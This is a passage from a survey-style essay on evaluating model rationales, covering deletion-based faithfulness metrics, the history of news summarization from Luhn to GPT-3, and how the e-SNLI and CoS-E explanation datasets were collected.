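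Subtracting the second score from the first cancels the full-text term and leaves p(rationale alone) − p(text without the rationale), which is 0.45 here. The difference therefore compares the model's behaviour on two incomplete texts.

When a model only ranks words, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and average the results. On film reviews, they compared three ways of ranking words for the same classifier, with random rankings as a baseline. Three of the four rows show how the scores can disagree.

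| Film reviews | Agreement with people (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random ranking | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets, meaning that removing the words it selected changed the model's output the most. But on five of them, the words attention selected matched people's choices better than LIME's did. LIME's high comprehensiveness isn't very surprising, since LIME itself finds important words by removing words and observing the output. Lyu and colleagues consider this the most basic problem with deletion tests, which treat one method of explanation as the truth and judge the others against it.

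Human highlights may not do well on the deletion scores either. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) points out that it is contradictory to use them as a gold standard when a model that imitates them may score poorly on sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

DeYoung and colleagues didn't report deletion scores for select-then-predict models because they considered those models faithful by construction. But Yu and colleagues had just found signs of hidden codes in such models.

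### Why the scores do not fit written rationales

One CoS-E question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. The choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and the written rationale is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time". Comprehensiveness can't be computed for this rationale because that requires deleting it from the question, and the sentence doesn't appear there.

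Sufficiency looks more promising, since a model can try to answer from the sentence alone. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith tested this with explanations written by people. They trained one language model to answer from the explanation and the list of choices, and another that also saw the question. On the later version of CoS-E, the first got 68.6% right and the second 80.8%. For e-SNLI the gap was only one point, 97.7% against 98.7%, probably because its annotators were told to write self-contained explanations. A good explanation can get a bad sufficiency score because it depends on the question, as explanations in conversation usually do.

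A bad explanation can also get a good score just by stating the answer, which Lyu and colleagues call label leakage. They note that leakage is hard to avoid even in decent explanations, because a contradiction is difficult to explain without a word like "not".

Overlap fails for the simpler reason that it measures shared words, not meaning. "People eat together to enjoy themselves" is a reasonable answer to the hamburger question but shares no words with the reference sentence, while "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a bad stomach" shares seven of its nine words with the reference and supports the wrong choice. BLEU and ROUGE, a similar score common in summarization, both have this problem. Wiegreffe and colleagues refused to report BLEU for their models, citing its low correlation with human judgments and the many valid rationales one example can have.

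Researchers have tried to build substitutes. Wiegreffe and colleagues add noise to a model's input and check whether its labels and explanations degrade at about the same noise level. If the labels degrade while the explanations stay intact, the two are probably only weakly related. They also check whether the same input words matter for both, but this requires another explanation method to identify those words. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) measures how much relevant information a rationale adds to the input and the label, so a rationale that merely restates the answer scores low.

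In *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, Ambsdorf (2023) adapted sufficiency and comprehensiveness to written explanations of answers about pictures, and added a third score that compares the inputs that mattered for the answer with those that mattered for the explanation. As a check, Ambsdorf rebuilt a model so that its explanations had to depend more on the part that produced the answer, which should have made them more faithful. On one dataset, the third score rose for the text input but not for the images, and on a second dataset it rose for neither.

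*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applies the deletion test to the explanation itself. A language model names the five words in an explanation that mattered most to its choice. It then gets the question again, with those words blacked out of the explanation, and may reply that it has too little information. If the model names the right words, this test can show that its choice depended on the explanation's content, but not that the explanation describes how a model reached an answer without it.

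### How much did ease of measurement matter?

ERASER had no way to score the written explanations in CoS-E and e-SNLI, and it left them out. Weak text generation can't be the reason, since people had already written these explanations. *FRAME* (2022) found the same imbalance across work on evaluating rationales, most of which dealt with extractive ones, while few papers considered free text. The cluster of extractive papers from 2021 in the survey by Gurrapu and colleagues also fits this pattern, since it came soon after ERASER.

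However, extraction was popular before these scores existed, and the lack of a good test did not stop people from generating explanations. Wiegreffe and colleagues cite ten studies from 2016 to 2020 whose models predict a label and write a rationale together. Extraction was more common in pipelines, which have a claim to faithfulness because they produce a rationale first and then predict from it. Wiegreffe and colleagues list 11 earlier pipeline studies, seven of which used only extracted rationales. The other four all included common-sense questions or inference, where highlights explain least.

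Ease of measurement probably kept research on *faithfulness* close to extraction, while researchers who mainly wanted convincing explanations turned to written ones. This effect is limited to part of the field, but it matters because faithfulness is what makes a rationale an explanation of a model.

### The objection to deleting words

The advantage matters only if the deletion scores work, and there is a serious reason to doubt them. Deleting "smelled of damp" from the earlier hotel review leaves "The room. We took the early ferry home". Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution because the model's training data contained nothing like them. If the model's confidence drops, the cause could be the missing evidence or the broken sentence.

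Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this usual form of the objection is slightly off. For a particular trained model, removing the words clearly enough caused the output to change. Their concern is that training taught the model nothing about texts with words removed, so the new output depends on accidents like the model's random starting values.

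They imagine a model that learns to rate single words as positive or negative, and a test that replaces every word with the same blank, which never occurred in training. Suppose the model gives "awful" a 0.95 probability of being negative. If it happens to give the blank 0.50, "awful" gets a comprehensiveness of 0.45. A model from another training run might give the blank 0.90, and the score would be 0.05, even though both models learned the same thing about "awful".

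Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that the problem behind this objection can be exploited to inflate scores. They put a wrapper around an ordinary classifier that detects whether a text is complete, a rationale on its own, or a text with its rationale removed. The wrapper passes complete texts to the classifier. For the other two, it outputs whatever probability gives the best score. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of attention highlights rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions were the same and the highlights essentially the same. Random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored without the wrapper.

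This wrapper shows that a worthless rationale can get a high score, and that trying to maximize these scores is risky. It doesn't discredit published scores by itself, because no honest researcher would build it.

### Attempts to repair the test

One reply, known as remove and retrain, also deletes the supposedly important words from the training texts and trains a new model on what remains, so that the training and test texts are incomplete in the same way. But this tests the new model instead of the one that needed explaining. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) adds that if the new model still does well, the explanation may have missed the important words, or the texts may have contained the same evidence twice.

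Hase and colleagues instead prepare the model in advance. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label but with between 50% and 95% of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets and made the models far more robust to missing words. It also lowered comprehensiveness on BoolQ from 55.8 to 31.6 on a scale of 100, with rationales chosen by random search. On SNLI, the inference dataset behind e-SNLI, a method called Anchors beat LIME on sufficiency with ordinary models (11.9 against 20.0) but lost to it with the prepared ones (31.0 against 27.1). Addressing the objection can therefore change which method looks better.

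This is probably the best of the repairs, but it only helps people who can train the model themselves. Other repairs change the test instead. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) deletes words partially rather than completely, and *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) describes the resulting scores as more robust. *LIME-LLM* (2026) tests models on fluent rewrites instead of text with words missing.

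Lyu and colleagues don't include deletion tests among the methods they recommend. One method they do include is planting a known cue in the data. Researchers shuffle the labels of a set of reviews so that the content no longer predicts them, then change every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the rest. Any model that then beats chance must be using the articles, so a faithful highlight must include them. This would work for written rationales too, since a reader can check whether the explanation mentions the articles. It is only a sanity check, though, because an explanation method that passes in this artificial setting may still be unfaithful in a natural one.

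### Highlights produced by language models

A language model can produce a highlight when prompted to explain its own answer, with no selector or special training. This kind of explanation is called a self-explanation. Brandl and Eberle tested such highlights from four fairly small open models (Gemma3 12B, Llama3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B) in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024, revised in 2026).

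They used three tasks. The first was judging sentences from film reviews, some of them also in Danish and Italian. The second was finding signs of forced labour in news articles, using a dataset from Mendez Guzman and colleagues. The third was checking claims about climate change against Wikipedia passages, for which they had three people highlight the evidence for about 100 claims.

Agreement with people depended heavily on the task. For film reviews, kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, though it fell to just above 0.3 for some models in Danish and Italian. For forced labour it ranged from 0.12 to 0.48, and was higher for excessive overtime and violence, which have obvious keywords, than for abuse of vulnerability. For climate claims it was between 0.12 and 0.24, but the human annotators only reached 0.36 with each other.

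To test faithfulness on the first two tasks, Brandl and Eberle masked the highlighted words a few at a time and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. The model's own highlights were at least as faithful overall as the human highlights. Masking the first 5% to 10% of the text had the largest effect when the words came from the model's highlights. Attribution methods, which calculate each token's contribution from inside the network, did less well at this stage and often gave high importance to formatting, such as the marker that opens the text.

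The comparison with human highlights seems fair, but the one with attribution methods is less so. Models and people supplied words in no order of importance, so Brandl and Eberle searched for the order that made the score fall fastest, but kept the attribution methods' own rankings. When the models' words were in random order, the effect was much weaker. The test also covers only correct answers, whereas a faithful method should also be able to explain mistakes.

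Other results conflict. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) tested ChatGPT on film-review sentences, asking for the explanation either before or after the answer, and found that neither self-explanations nor attribution methods were clearly better. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Fayyaz and colleagues that found attribution methods more faithful than prompted highlights and closer to human highlights.

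Brandl and Eberle study extractive explanations because they are easier to evaluate. These explanations are grounded in the input, so they can be compared with human highlights using methods developed over many years, while tests for free text are still under development. Brandl and Eberle concede that free-text explanations might be more useful and more realistic. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes the field as having moved from highlights towards free text and written reasoning, yet two of the thesis's six papers are about how to evaluate highlights. Ease of evaluation is still a reason to study extraction, even though weak text generation no longer is.

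It may not last much longer, because counterfactual explanations can include new words and are still easy to test. In these, the model edits the input just enough to change its own answer. For the hotel program that counts "ferry" as negative, changing "ferry" to "bus" would flip the label, while changing "damp" to "lavender" would not. Anyone can check this by running the edited review through the program, which requires no reference text and leaves no broken sentence. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) studies this style alongside lists of important words and copies of the input with those words redacted.

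*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that counterfactuals can be highly faithful but each one needs checking. Larger models seem to produce better ones. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-percentage-point increase in how often the edit actually flipped the model's answer, and larger models' edits also overlapped more with human highlights. A successful flip shows that the edited words affected the answer, but the reader still has to work out why, for example why a ferry should count against a hotel.

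## News summarization: the shift from copying to writing

The forecast that rationales will move from copying to writing is based on the history of automatic summarization. Most summarization research used news articles, which are plentiful and often come with a short summary by a journalist.

In 1958 Hans Peter Luhn, an engineer at IBM, published a method for producing abstracts by computer. The program counted the words in an article, ignored common ones such as "the", and took the remaining frequent words as signs of the topic. It then looked in each sentence for a stretch where these words were close together. The sentence's score was the square of the number of topic words in that stretch, divided by its length in words, so four topic words in a stretch of seven scored 4²/7, or about 2.3. The highest-scoring sentences became the abstract.

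Later systems kept the procedure but scored sentences differently. Some gave extra weight to words that were frequent in the article but rare elsewhere. TextRank, from 2004, favoured sentences that resembled many others in the text, much as Google's PageRank favours web pages that many others link to. In the 2010s, neural networks learned from examples which sentences to keep.

Early news summarizers copied sentences from the article because no program could write reliably. A copied sentence is as grammatical as the original and normally keeps its meaning. *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2024) calls extracts inherently faithful, though prone to repetition and incoherence. "Inherently" is a little too strong, because a copied sentence can mislead out of context. If "He resigned on Tuesday" follows a sentence about a different man, readers may think the wrong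 man resigned. But such errors are limited compared with those a bad text generator can make.

### How good can copying get?

By 2009 some researchers thought that extracting important sentences was a solved problem. Genest, Lapalme and Yousfi-Monod (2009), in *HEXTAC*, checked this by entering extracts made by hand in that year's Text Analysis Conference, a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For each of 44 topics, entrants received a short request for information and ten news articles to summarize in at most 100 words. They then wrote another summary of ten later articles, limited to what was new.

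Five computer scientists with experience in summarization made all 88 summaries from unedited sentences. For each summary, they read about 232 sentences and kept three to five, which took 20 minutes on average. The competition's assessors then scored these summaries alongside the automatic entries and summaries that other people had written freely. To score content, they listed the facts in the freely written summaries, weighted each fact by how many of those summaries mentioned it, and measured how much of the total weight an entry covered. The table gives the scores for the first set of articles.

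| | Content (0 to 1) | Language (1 to 10) | Overall quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People writing freely | 0.683 | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| People copying sentences | 0.352 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| Best automatic score | 0.383 | 5.9 | 5.2 |

The hand-made extracts beat all 52 automatic systems on language and overall quality, but fell far below the summaries that people wrote freely. On content, the best program scored slightly higher than the people copying sentences for the first set of articles, and lower for the second (0.307 against 0.324). So by 2009 programs could find about as much information as experts could fit into 100 words of whole sentences. Better selection could still make extracts more readable, but fitting in much more content would take rewriting. The five people who made the extracts sometimes had to leave out a better sentence because they couldn't cut a word or two to make room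 for it, and they had to reject informative sentences because of a pronoun that made no sense out of context.

Genest and colleagues conclude that pure extraction will never come close to free writing. This is probably right for extracting whole sentences under a 100-word limit, but they are right to call their ceiling "soft". None of the five people who extracted the summaries was a professional summarizer or a native speaker of English. When two of them worked on the same articles, the second picked only about 15% of the sentences the first had picked. The five also had different priorities. The extractor with the highest average score for content (0.392) had the lowest for overall quality (4.1), and the one with the lowest for content (0.278) had the highest for overall quality (7.6). In a fuller account in French, *Jusqu’où peut-on aller avec les méthodes par extraction* (2010), they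 observe that poor language almost always lowered the overall score, while content mattered mainly among summaries that read well.

How far this ceiling applies to rationales depends on the task. A summary of ten articles has to be connected prose, and copying whole sentences wastes space. A highlight in a beer review only has to point to the evidence, so it can be as short as two words, and the surrounding text gives it context. HexTac is therefore a stronger argument for written summaries than for written rationales.

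### ROUGE

Competitions with human assessors are slow and expensive, so most researchers relied on ROUGE, which compares a summary with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the two summaries share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of adjacent words they share. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both, allowing gaps. Each version can combine precision and recall into an F1 score, which papers usually multiply by 100.

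Suppose the reference is "The council closed the old bridge on Monday" and a system produces "The council closed the bridge". All five of the system's words are in the reference, which has eight, so precision is 5/5, recall is 5/8 and ROUGE-1 is 76.9. Three of the system's four word pairs are among the seven in the reference, so ROUGE-2 is 54.5. The five shared words are in the same order, so ROUGE-L is also 76.9.

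Like other overlap scores, ROUGE ignores meaning. "The council opened the old bridge on Monday" is false but gets a higher ROUGE-1, 87.5. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) gives a real example of the opposite error. The reference summary for an article about people smugglers is "cnn investigation uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring". The paper describes "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" as a valid summary of the same article, but it scores 0.

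ROUGE therefore tends to favour copying when the reference summaries reuse the article's wording. This was true of the most popular dataset, CNN/Daily Mail, which pairs about 300,000 online articles with the bullet points published beside them. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *NEWSROOM*, compared CNN/Daily Mail with other datasets and with individual news publishers' summaries, and found that its summaries borrowed the most from their articles.

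### A network that copies and writes

Modern neural networks began writing summaries in 2015, at first mostly single headlines. On full articles they made strange mistakes. In an example from See and colleagues, the article said that Muhammadu Buhari, who had just won Nigeria's presidency, was confident that his administration could "thwart criminals" who contributed to instability. Their basic network wrote that the administration would be able to "destabilize nigeria's economy". It had replaced the rare word "thwart" with a more common one and continued the sentence from that word. It also couldn't produce Buhari's name, which was missing from its vocabulary.

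Their solution, the pointer-generator network, can either write a word or copy one. At each step it calculates a probability for every word in its vocabulary, as an ordinary text generator does. It also spreads its attention over the words of the article, in shares that add up to 1. A third number, p_gen, sets the balance between writing and copying. The probability that the next word is w is

P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × (total attention on w in the article)

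Suppose writing alone would give "destabilize" a probability of 0.30 and "thwart" 0.01, but 0.70 of the attention is on "thwart" in the article. If p_gen is 0.2, "thwart" gets 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.562. "Destabilize" isn't in the article, so it gets 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06. The same formula lets the network output a name that never appeared in its training data, because copying doesn't depend on the vocabulary.

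The network still repeated itself, so See and colleagues added a record of how much attention each word had already received and a penalty for attending to the same words again. This almost eliminated repetition. On CNN/Daily Mail, ROUGE-1 rose from 31.3 for the basic network to 36.4 with copying, and to 39.5 with the attention record and penalty added. But using the article's first three sentences as the summary scored 40.3.

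See and colleagues offer two explanations for why an article's first three sentences outscore their network's summaries. The first is that journalists put the most important information first, and the network did better when it read only about the first 400 words than when it read 800. The second is that there are many reasonable ways to choose three or four highlights from an article of 39 sentences, and even more ways to phrase them, so copying the opening sentences is the safest way to match one particular reference. But the first three sentences also scored higher on METEOR (22.2 to 18.7), which gives credit for synonyms and paraphrases as well as exact matches, so ROUGE's reliance on exact words can't be the whole explanation.

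The network also wrote much less than its design allowed. Its average p_gen was 0.53 by the end of training but only 0.17 on new articles, so it mostly copied. It copied whole sentences from the article 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the journalists.

In 2018, copying still beat writing in human ratings as well as on ROUGE. Grusky and colleagues collected 1.3 million summaries from 38 publishers, trained several systems and had people rate 60 summaries from each system. The article's first three sentences got the highest marks for informativeness, relevance, fluency and coherence, with an average of 4.08. TextRank averaged 3.81, the best pointer-generator 3.73, and a network that could write but not copy 2.40.

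### What the 2019 result was

Gurrapu and colleagues claim in their survey that language models moved the field towards writing, relying mainly on *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders* (Liu and Lapata, 2019). Liu and Lapata built two summarizers on BERT. The extractive one scores each sentence and takes the top three, skipping any that shares a three-word sequence with one already chosen. The abstractive one passes BERT's encoding of the article to a second network, which is trained from scratch and writes the summary word by word.

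They tested both on CNN/Daily Mail and *New York Times* articles, but only the abstractive one on XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores. The *New York Times* column uses recall instead of F1, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| | CNN/Daily Mail | *New York Times* | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of the article | 40.42 | 39.58 | 16.30 |
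| Extractive model | 43.25 | 46.66 | not reported |
| Abstractive model | 42.13 | 49.02 | 38.81 |
| Extract chosen with sight of the reference | 52.59 | 49.18 | 29.79 |

The extractive model outscored the abstractive one on CNN/Daily Mail, the most widely used test, but the abstractive model did better on the *New York Times*. Extraction could not compete on XSum, where even a sentence chosen by consulting the reference summary scored nine points lower than the abstractive model. XSum's references are highly original, with 83% of their word pairs absent from the article, compared with 52% to 55% for the other two datasets. Because those two are so similar on this measure, the originality of the references can't explain why the winner changed between them.

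Liu and Lapata also had people answer questions on 20 articles after reading only a summary. On CNN/Daily Mail, readers of the extracts scored 58.9 and readers of the written summaries 56.1. On the *New York Times*, the two groups scored about the same, 41.9 with extracts and 41.8 with written summaries.

This fits poorly with the survey's account, in which extraction stopped improving and writing took over. The best earlier extractive system that Liu and Lapata list for CNN/Daily Mail scored 41.59, so BERT had just improved extraction by more than a point and a half. Their results are good evidence that pretraining helped both methods. They also found that training the abstractive model to select sentences before training it to write summaries raised its score from 41.72 to 42.13.

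### Invented facts

Higher ROUGE scores did not mean that the new summaries were true. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had three trained annotators check summaries of 500 XSum articles, including four systems' summaries and the journalists' own. The annotators marked any words that the article didn't support as hallucinations, but allowed fair paraphrases and inferences.

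One article reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A pointer-generator network wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor, in a summary that scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1. "Nigel" is an extrinsic hallucination, a detail that isn't in the article. Another system described Sadiq Khan, the likely opponent, as a former mayor. This is an intrinsic hallucination, because it wrongly combines people and offices from the article.

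Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated if all three annotators marked the same word. The rate ranged from 73.1% for a system built on BERT to 79.3% for a similar system without pretraining, and was 76.9% for the journalists' summaries.

XSum uses the introductory sentence of each BBC article as the reference and removes it from the text the system reads. Journalists often put a full name, date or place in that sentence and don't repeat it, so the reference contains true facts that can't be found in the rest of the article. A network trained to imitate these references learns to add names and dates but has no reliable way to get them right. Only about a tenth of the hallucinated summaries from the system built on BERT were judged factually correct by all three annotators. The systems also distorted the article's content more often than journalists did, with intrinsic hallucinations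 in 17% to 20% of their summaries, compared with 7% of the journalists'.

Maynez and colleagues argue that systems that hallucinate in one-sentence summaries must also hallucinate in longer ones, which are harder to write. The rates may differ, though, because they depend heavily on the training data.

*Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026) looked at 50 CNN/Daily Mail articles and found that 97% of the words in summaries by BART, a pretrained text generator, came from the article, compared with 83% in the journalists' summaries. A system that copies this much can still combine words into a false claim, but it is less likely to invent a name.

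ROUGE was little help in finding these errors. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.20 with the annotators' judgments of faithfulness. A program that estimates whether the article implies the summary did better, at 0.43.

### Readers choose GPT-3

The clearest break came with GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI that can summarize an article given only an instruction. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared it with two other systems, BRIO and T0. BRIO was trained on the standard datasets, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, and had the best published ROUGE scores on both. T0 follows written instructions, as GPT-3 does, but its training included those datasets.

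Goyal and colleagues collected 100 new articles each from CNN and the BBC, so that no system could have seen them. Three people read the summaries of each article and chose the best and the worst, with ties allowed. By majority vote, GPT-3 was best for 58% of the CNN articles, against 36% for BRIO and 8% for T0. For the BBC articles, it was best for 57%, against 20% for BRIO and 30% for T0. The readers' preferences varied, and the three chose GPT-3 unanimously for fewer than 30% of the articles.

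ROUGE gave the opposite ranking. On 500 older CNN articles with reference summaries, GPT-3 scored 24.7 on ROUGE-L and BRIO scored 31.4, a gap of about 7 points. On XSum the gap was 20 points. Researchers already distrusted small differences in ROUGE, but they had generally taken a gap of 5 points or more to reflect what people prefer. Programs that check summaries for factual errors also mostly gave GPT-3 low marks, although Goyal and colleagues rarely found an error when they read its summaries themselves.

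All three systems in this study write their summaries. No purely extractive system took part, so the study doesn't show whether writing beats copying. Readers also didn't favor new wording for its own sake. They preferred GPT-3's summaries of the BBC articles, in which about 16% of the words were absent from the article, compared with about 25% for BRIO and T0. When readers named BRIO's summary as the worst, they often complained of misleading or incorrect information.

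### Selecting sentences again

Hallucination has become less common but hasn't gone away. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o, a stronger model, to mark unsupported passages in summaries by small open models. On CNN/Daily Mail, GPT-4o found such passages in 17% of the summaries by Llama 3.1 8B and 64% of those by the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B. On XSum, the rates were 25% and 70%. The XSum figures aren't directly comparable with those of Maynez and colleagues, who used human annotators and a stricter rule for counting. The most capable models probably do better than either Llama.

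More reasoning doesn't reliably make summaries more faithful. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) compared GPT-4.1, given one plain request and eight more elaborate ones, with three models that reason before they answer. GPT-5, one of the three, had the best average faithfulness scores across eight datasets. But letting a reasoning model think for longer didn't reliably improve its summaries and sometimes made them less consistent with the source. Across the 12 methods, summaries that more closely resembled the references tended to be less faithful, with a correlation of −0.685. These are automatic scores of the kind that misjudged GPT-3, so they warrant some caution.

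Two of the eight elaborate requests reintroduced copying as an aid to writing. One had the model extract important sentences, then use them to write the summary. The other had it cite the source sentences that supported each sentence of the summary.

Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, go further and revive sentence selection itself. Their system has a language model write several summaries of the same article, splits them into sentences and picks the best few. Each sentence gets a score for covering important content and for agreeing with the source. The system then looks for a set with a high total score and little repetition:

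value of a set = sum of the sentence scores − α × (sum of the overlaps between pairs)

Suppose three sentences score 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60, the first two overlap by 0.8, each overlaps with the third by 0.1, and α is 0.5. The first two together score 1.75 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.35. The first and third score 1.50 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.45, so the system selects that pair even though the third sentence has the lowest individual score. Wang and colleagues mainly report a version that measures variety with a different formula but makes the same kind of trade-off.

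Researchers developed this sort of selection for extractive summarization, where the candidate sentences came from the article, but here a language model has written them all. On Multi-News, where each summary covers several articles, selection raised Llama 3 8B's score on one automatic fact-checker from 60.5 to 83.2, while ROUGE-1 fell from 38.8 to 32.2. Wang and colleagues concede that the fact-checking gain may be partly circular, because the system uses similar scores to choose its sentences. But human readers also favored the selected summaries, preferring them 61 times and the ordinary ones 26 times in 100 blind comparisons on CNN/Daily Mail articles. The selected summaries were very slightly less coherent, a weakness that extracts have always had.

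### What made the shift possible

Pretrained text generators were essential to the shift from copying to writing. The pointer-generator network had to learn English and summarization from the same news articles, and it relied on copying. GPT-3 could already write before it was given any articles to summarize. This advantage carries over to rationales, because the same models can write explanations.

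The summarization networks of 2017 to 2019 needed hundreds of thousands of reference summaries, which news publishers had already written as part of their normal work, in the form of bullet points, introductory sentences and descriptions for search engines. GPT-3 made such collections less necessary, and BRIO's trouble with BBC articles suggests that imitating them had become a disadvantage. No industry publishes reasons for a model's predictions as a by-product, so researchers who wanted examples of written rationales had to pay people to write them.

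Readers preferred GPT-3's summaries in human evaluations, even though those summaries scored worse on ROUGE, so the shift from copying to writing was visible in human judgments but not in the metric. Readers are sensible judges of a summary because it is written for them, but their preferences are much weaker evidence of whether a rationale is faithful.

Finally, a summary can be checked against its source. Annotators could mark "Nigel" as an invention because they had the article, and a program can score each sentence against the same text. Researchers could therefore count hallucinations and then reduce them. Fact-checking systems that use summarizers to justify their verdicts keep much of this advantage, because readers can consult the evidence. An explanation of a model's own decision is harder to check, since the input doesn't show how the model used it.

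## e-SNLI and CoS-E: the first large sets of written explanations

e-SNLI (2018) and CoS-E (2019), the two best-known collections of written rationales, contain explanations that researchers paid people to write. Both cover tasks where highlighting parts of the input explains little.

### Reasons that are not in the text

One CoS-E question asks why people couldn't understand a man after he got drunk. The choices are "lower standards", "slurred speech" and "falling down". A reader could highlight "drunk" and "couldn't understand", but no word in the question connects alcohol with unclear speech. The written explanation states the connection: "People who are drunk have difficulty speaking."

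e-SNLI consists of sentence pairs. In one pair, the first sentence describes an adult holding a stick and the second describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The label is contradiction, and the explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed". Highlighting "holds a stick" and "empty-handed" would work almost as well here, because most readers can fill in the rest.

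Highlights do worse when the reasoning has several steps. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) imagine a model that extracts the words "person", "woman", "mountain" and "outdoors". A reader can't tell from these whether the model has learned that a woman is a person or that a person is a woman, or whether it matched "woman" with "person" and "mountain" with "outdoors". Sometimes there is nothing to highlight. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a dataset of online comments, some of which contain personal attacks. A harmless comment gets its label because it contains no offensive words.

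Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced CoS-E in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. To measure how much more information the human-written explanations contain than the human highlights, they gave a classifier one or the other along with each question. Its accuracy was 63.8% with neither, 70.0% with the highlights and 89.8% with the explanations.

The comparison overstates how much the explanations help, because their writers had seen the correct answer and 58% of the explanations contain it. When Rajani and colleagues used only the 23% that share no word with any answer choice, accuracy was 67.6%, slightly below the result for highlights. The classifier also had fewer explanations to learn from in that test, but much of the 20-point lead probably came from explanations that named the answer.

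Even a convincing explanation may be unfaithful. A model might choose "slurred speech" only because that phrase often appears near "drunk" in its training text. In that case, a highlight on "drunk" would be more faithful.

### Collecting the explanations

e-SNLI adds explanations to SNLI, an existing set of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Camburu and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw a pair with its correct label, highlighted the words that mattered and then wrote an explanation. It had to reuse at least half of the highlighted words and add some others, since a good explanation should say how the key words are connected. So even this collection of written rationales started from highlights.

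Camburu and colleagues asked workers for explanations that make sense on their own, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women" instead of "It cannot be inferred they are women". For entailment, where the second sentence follows from the first, workers had to justify everything in the second sentence that was new. One good reason was enough for the other two labels. The web form rejected answers of fewer than three words and copies of either sentence. The researchers collected one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair, about 608,000 in all.

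The e-SNLI paper reports 6,325 workers and an average of 860 explanations per worker. Both numbers can't be right, because they imply more than five million explanations, far more than the dataset contains. If the number of workers is correct, the average was about 96. The error matters because Wiegreffe and Marasović cite the 860 figure as an example of too few people writing too much of a dataset, which allows a model to pick up the habits of individual writers.

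Some workers saved effort by fitting both sentences into a template, such as "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]". Camburu and colleagues listed these templates, found that 11% of the explanations were close to one, and had workers rewrite those. In the final check of 1,000 explanations, they found an error rate of 9.6% overall and 19.6% for entailment. Entailment is hard to explain when the second sentence only repeats part of the first, and many workers repeated it again. *NILE* (2020), a later model trained on e-SNLI, drops every explanation that contains the whole of either sentence, which leaves about 532,000 training examples.

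CoS-E is much smaller. Its first version has explanations for 8,560 questions with three answer choices each, and the second has 10,962 with five choices. The questions come from CommonsenseQA, an existing test. Workers again saw the correct answer, highlighted words in the question and wrote an explanation, this time of at least four words. Rajani and colleagues collected only one explanation per question and replaced uninformative ones, such as a statement that the answer is the only correct option.

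Many nonsensical explanations passed these checks. For example, a question about what you fill with ink to print has the answer "printer" and the explanation "health complications". In the second version, "rivers flow trough valleys" is the explanation for 529 questions, and Wiegreffe and Marasović suspect a single worker. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimate that about 20% of the explanations in that version are unrelated and repeated. The average length also fell, from 12.7 tokens in the first version to 7.0 in the second.

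Highlights can be bad too, but annotators can only highlight words that are in the input, so they could not have given "health complications" as an explanation for a question about ink. With free text, whoever commissions the dataset has to pay for checking as well as writing. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend having a second group of workers edit what the first group wrote, which would raise both the quality and the price.

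### An earlier start

Some of the algebra problems in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* came from a cheaper source, websites that publish practice questions with worked solutions for graduate admission tests. Ling and colleagues collected 34,202 of these problems. They then showed workers five at a time and asked them to write a new problem similar to one of the five, with its own solution. This produced another 70,318 problems, though some workers changed little more than the numbers.

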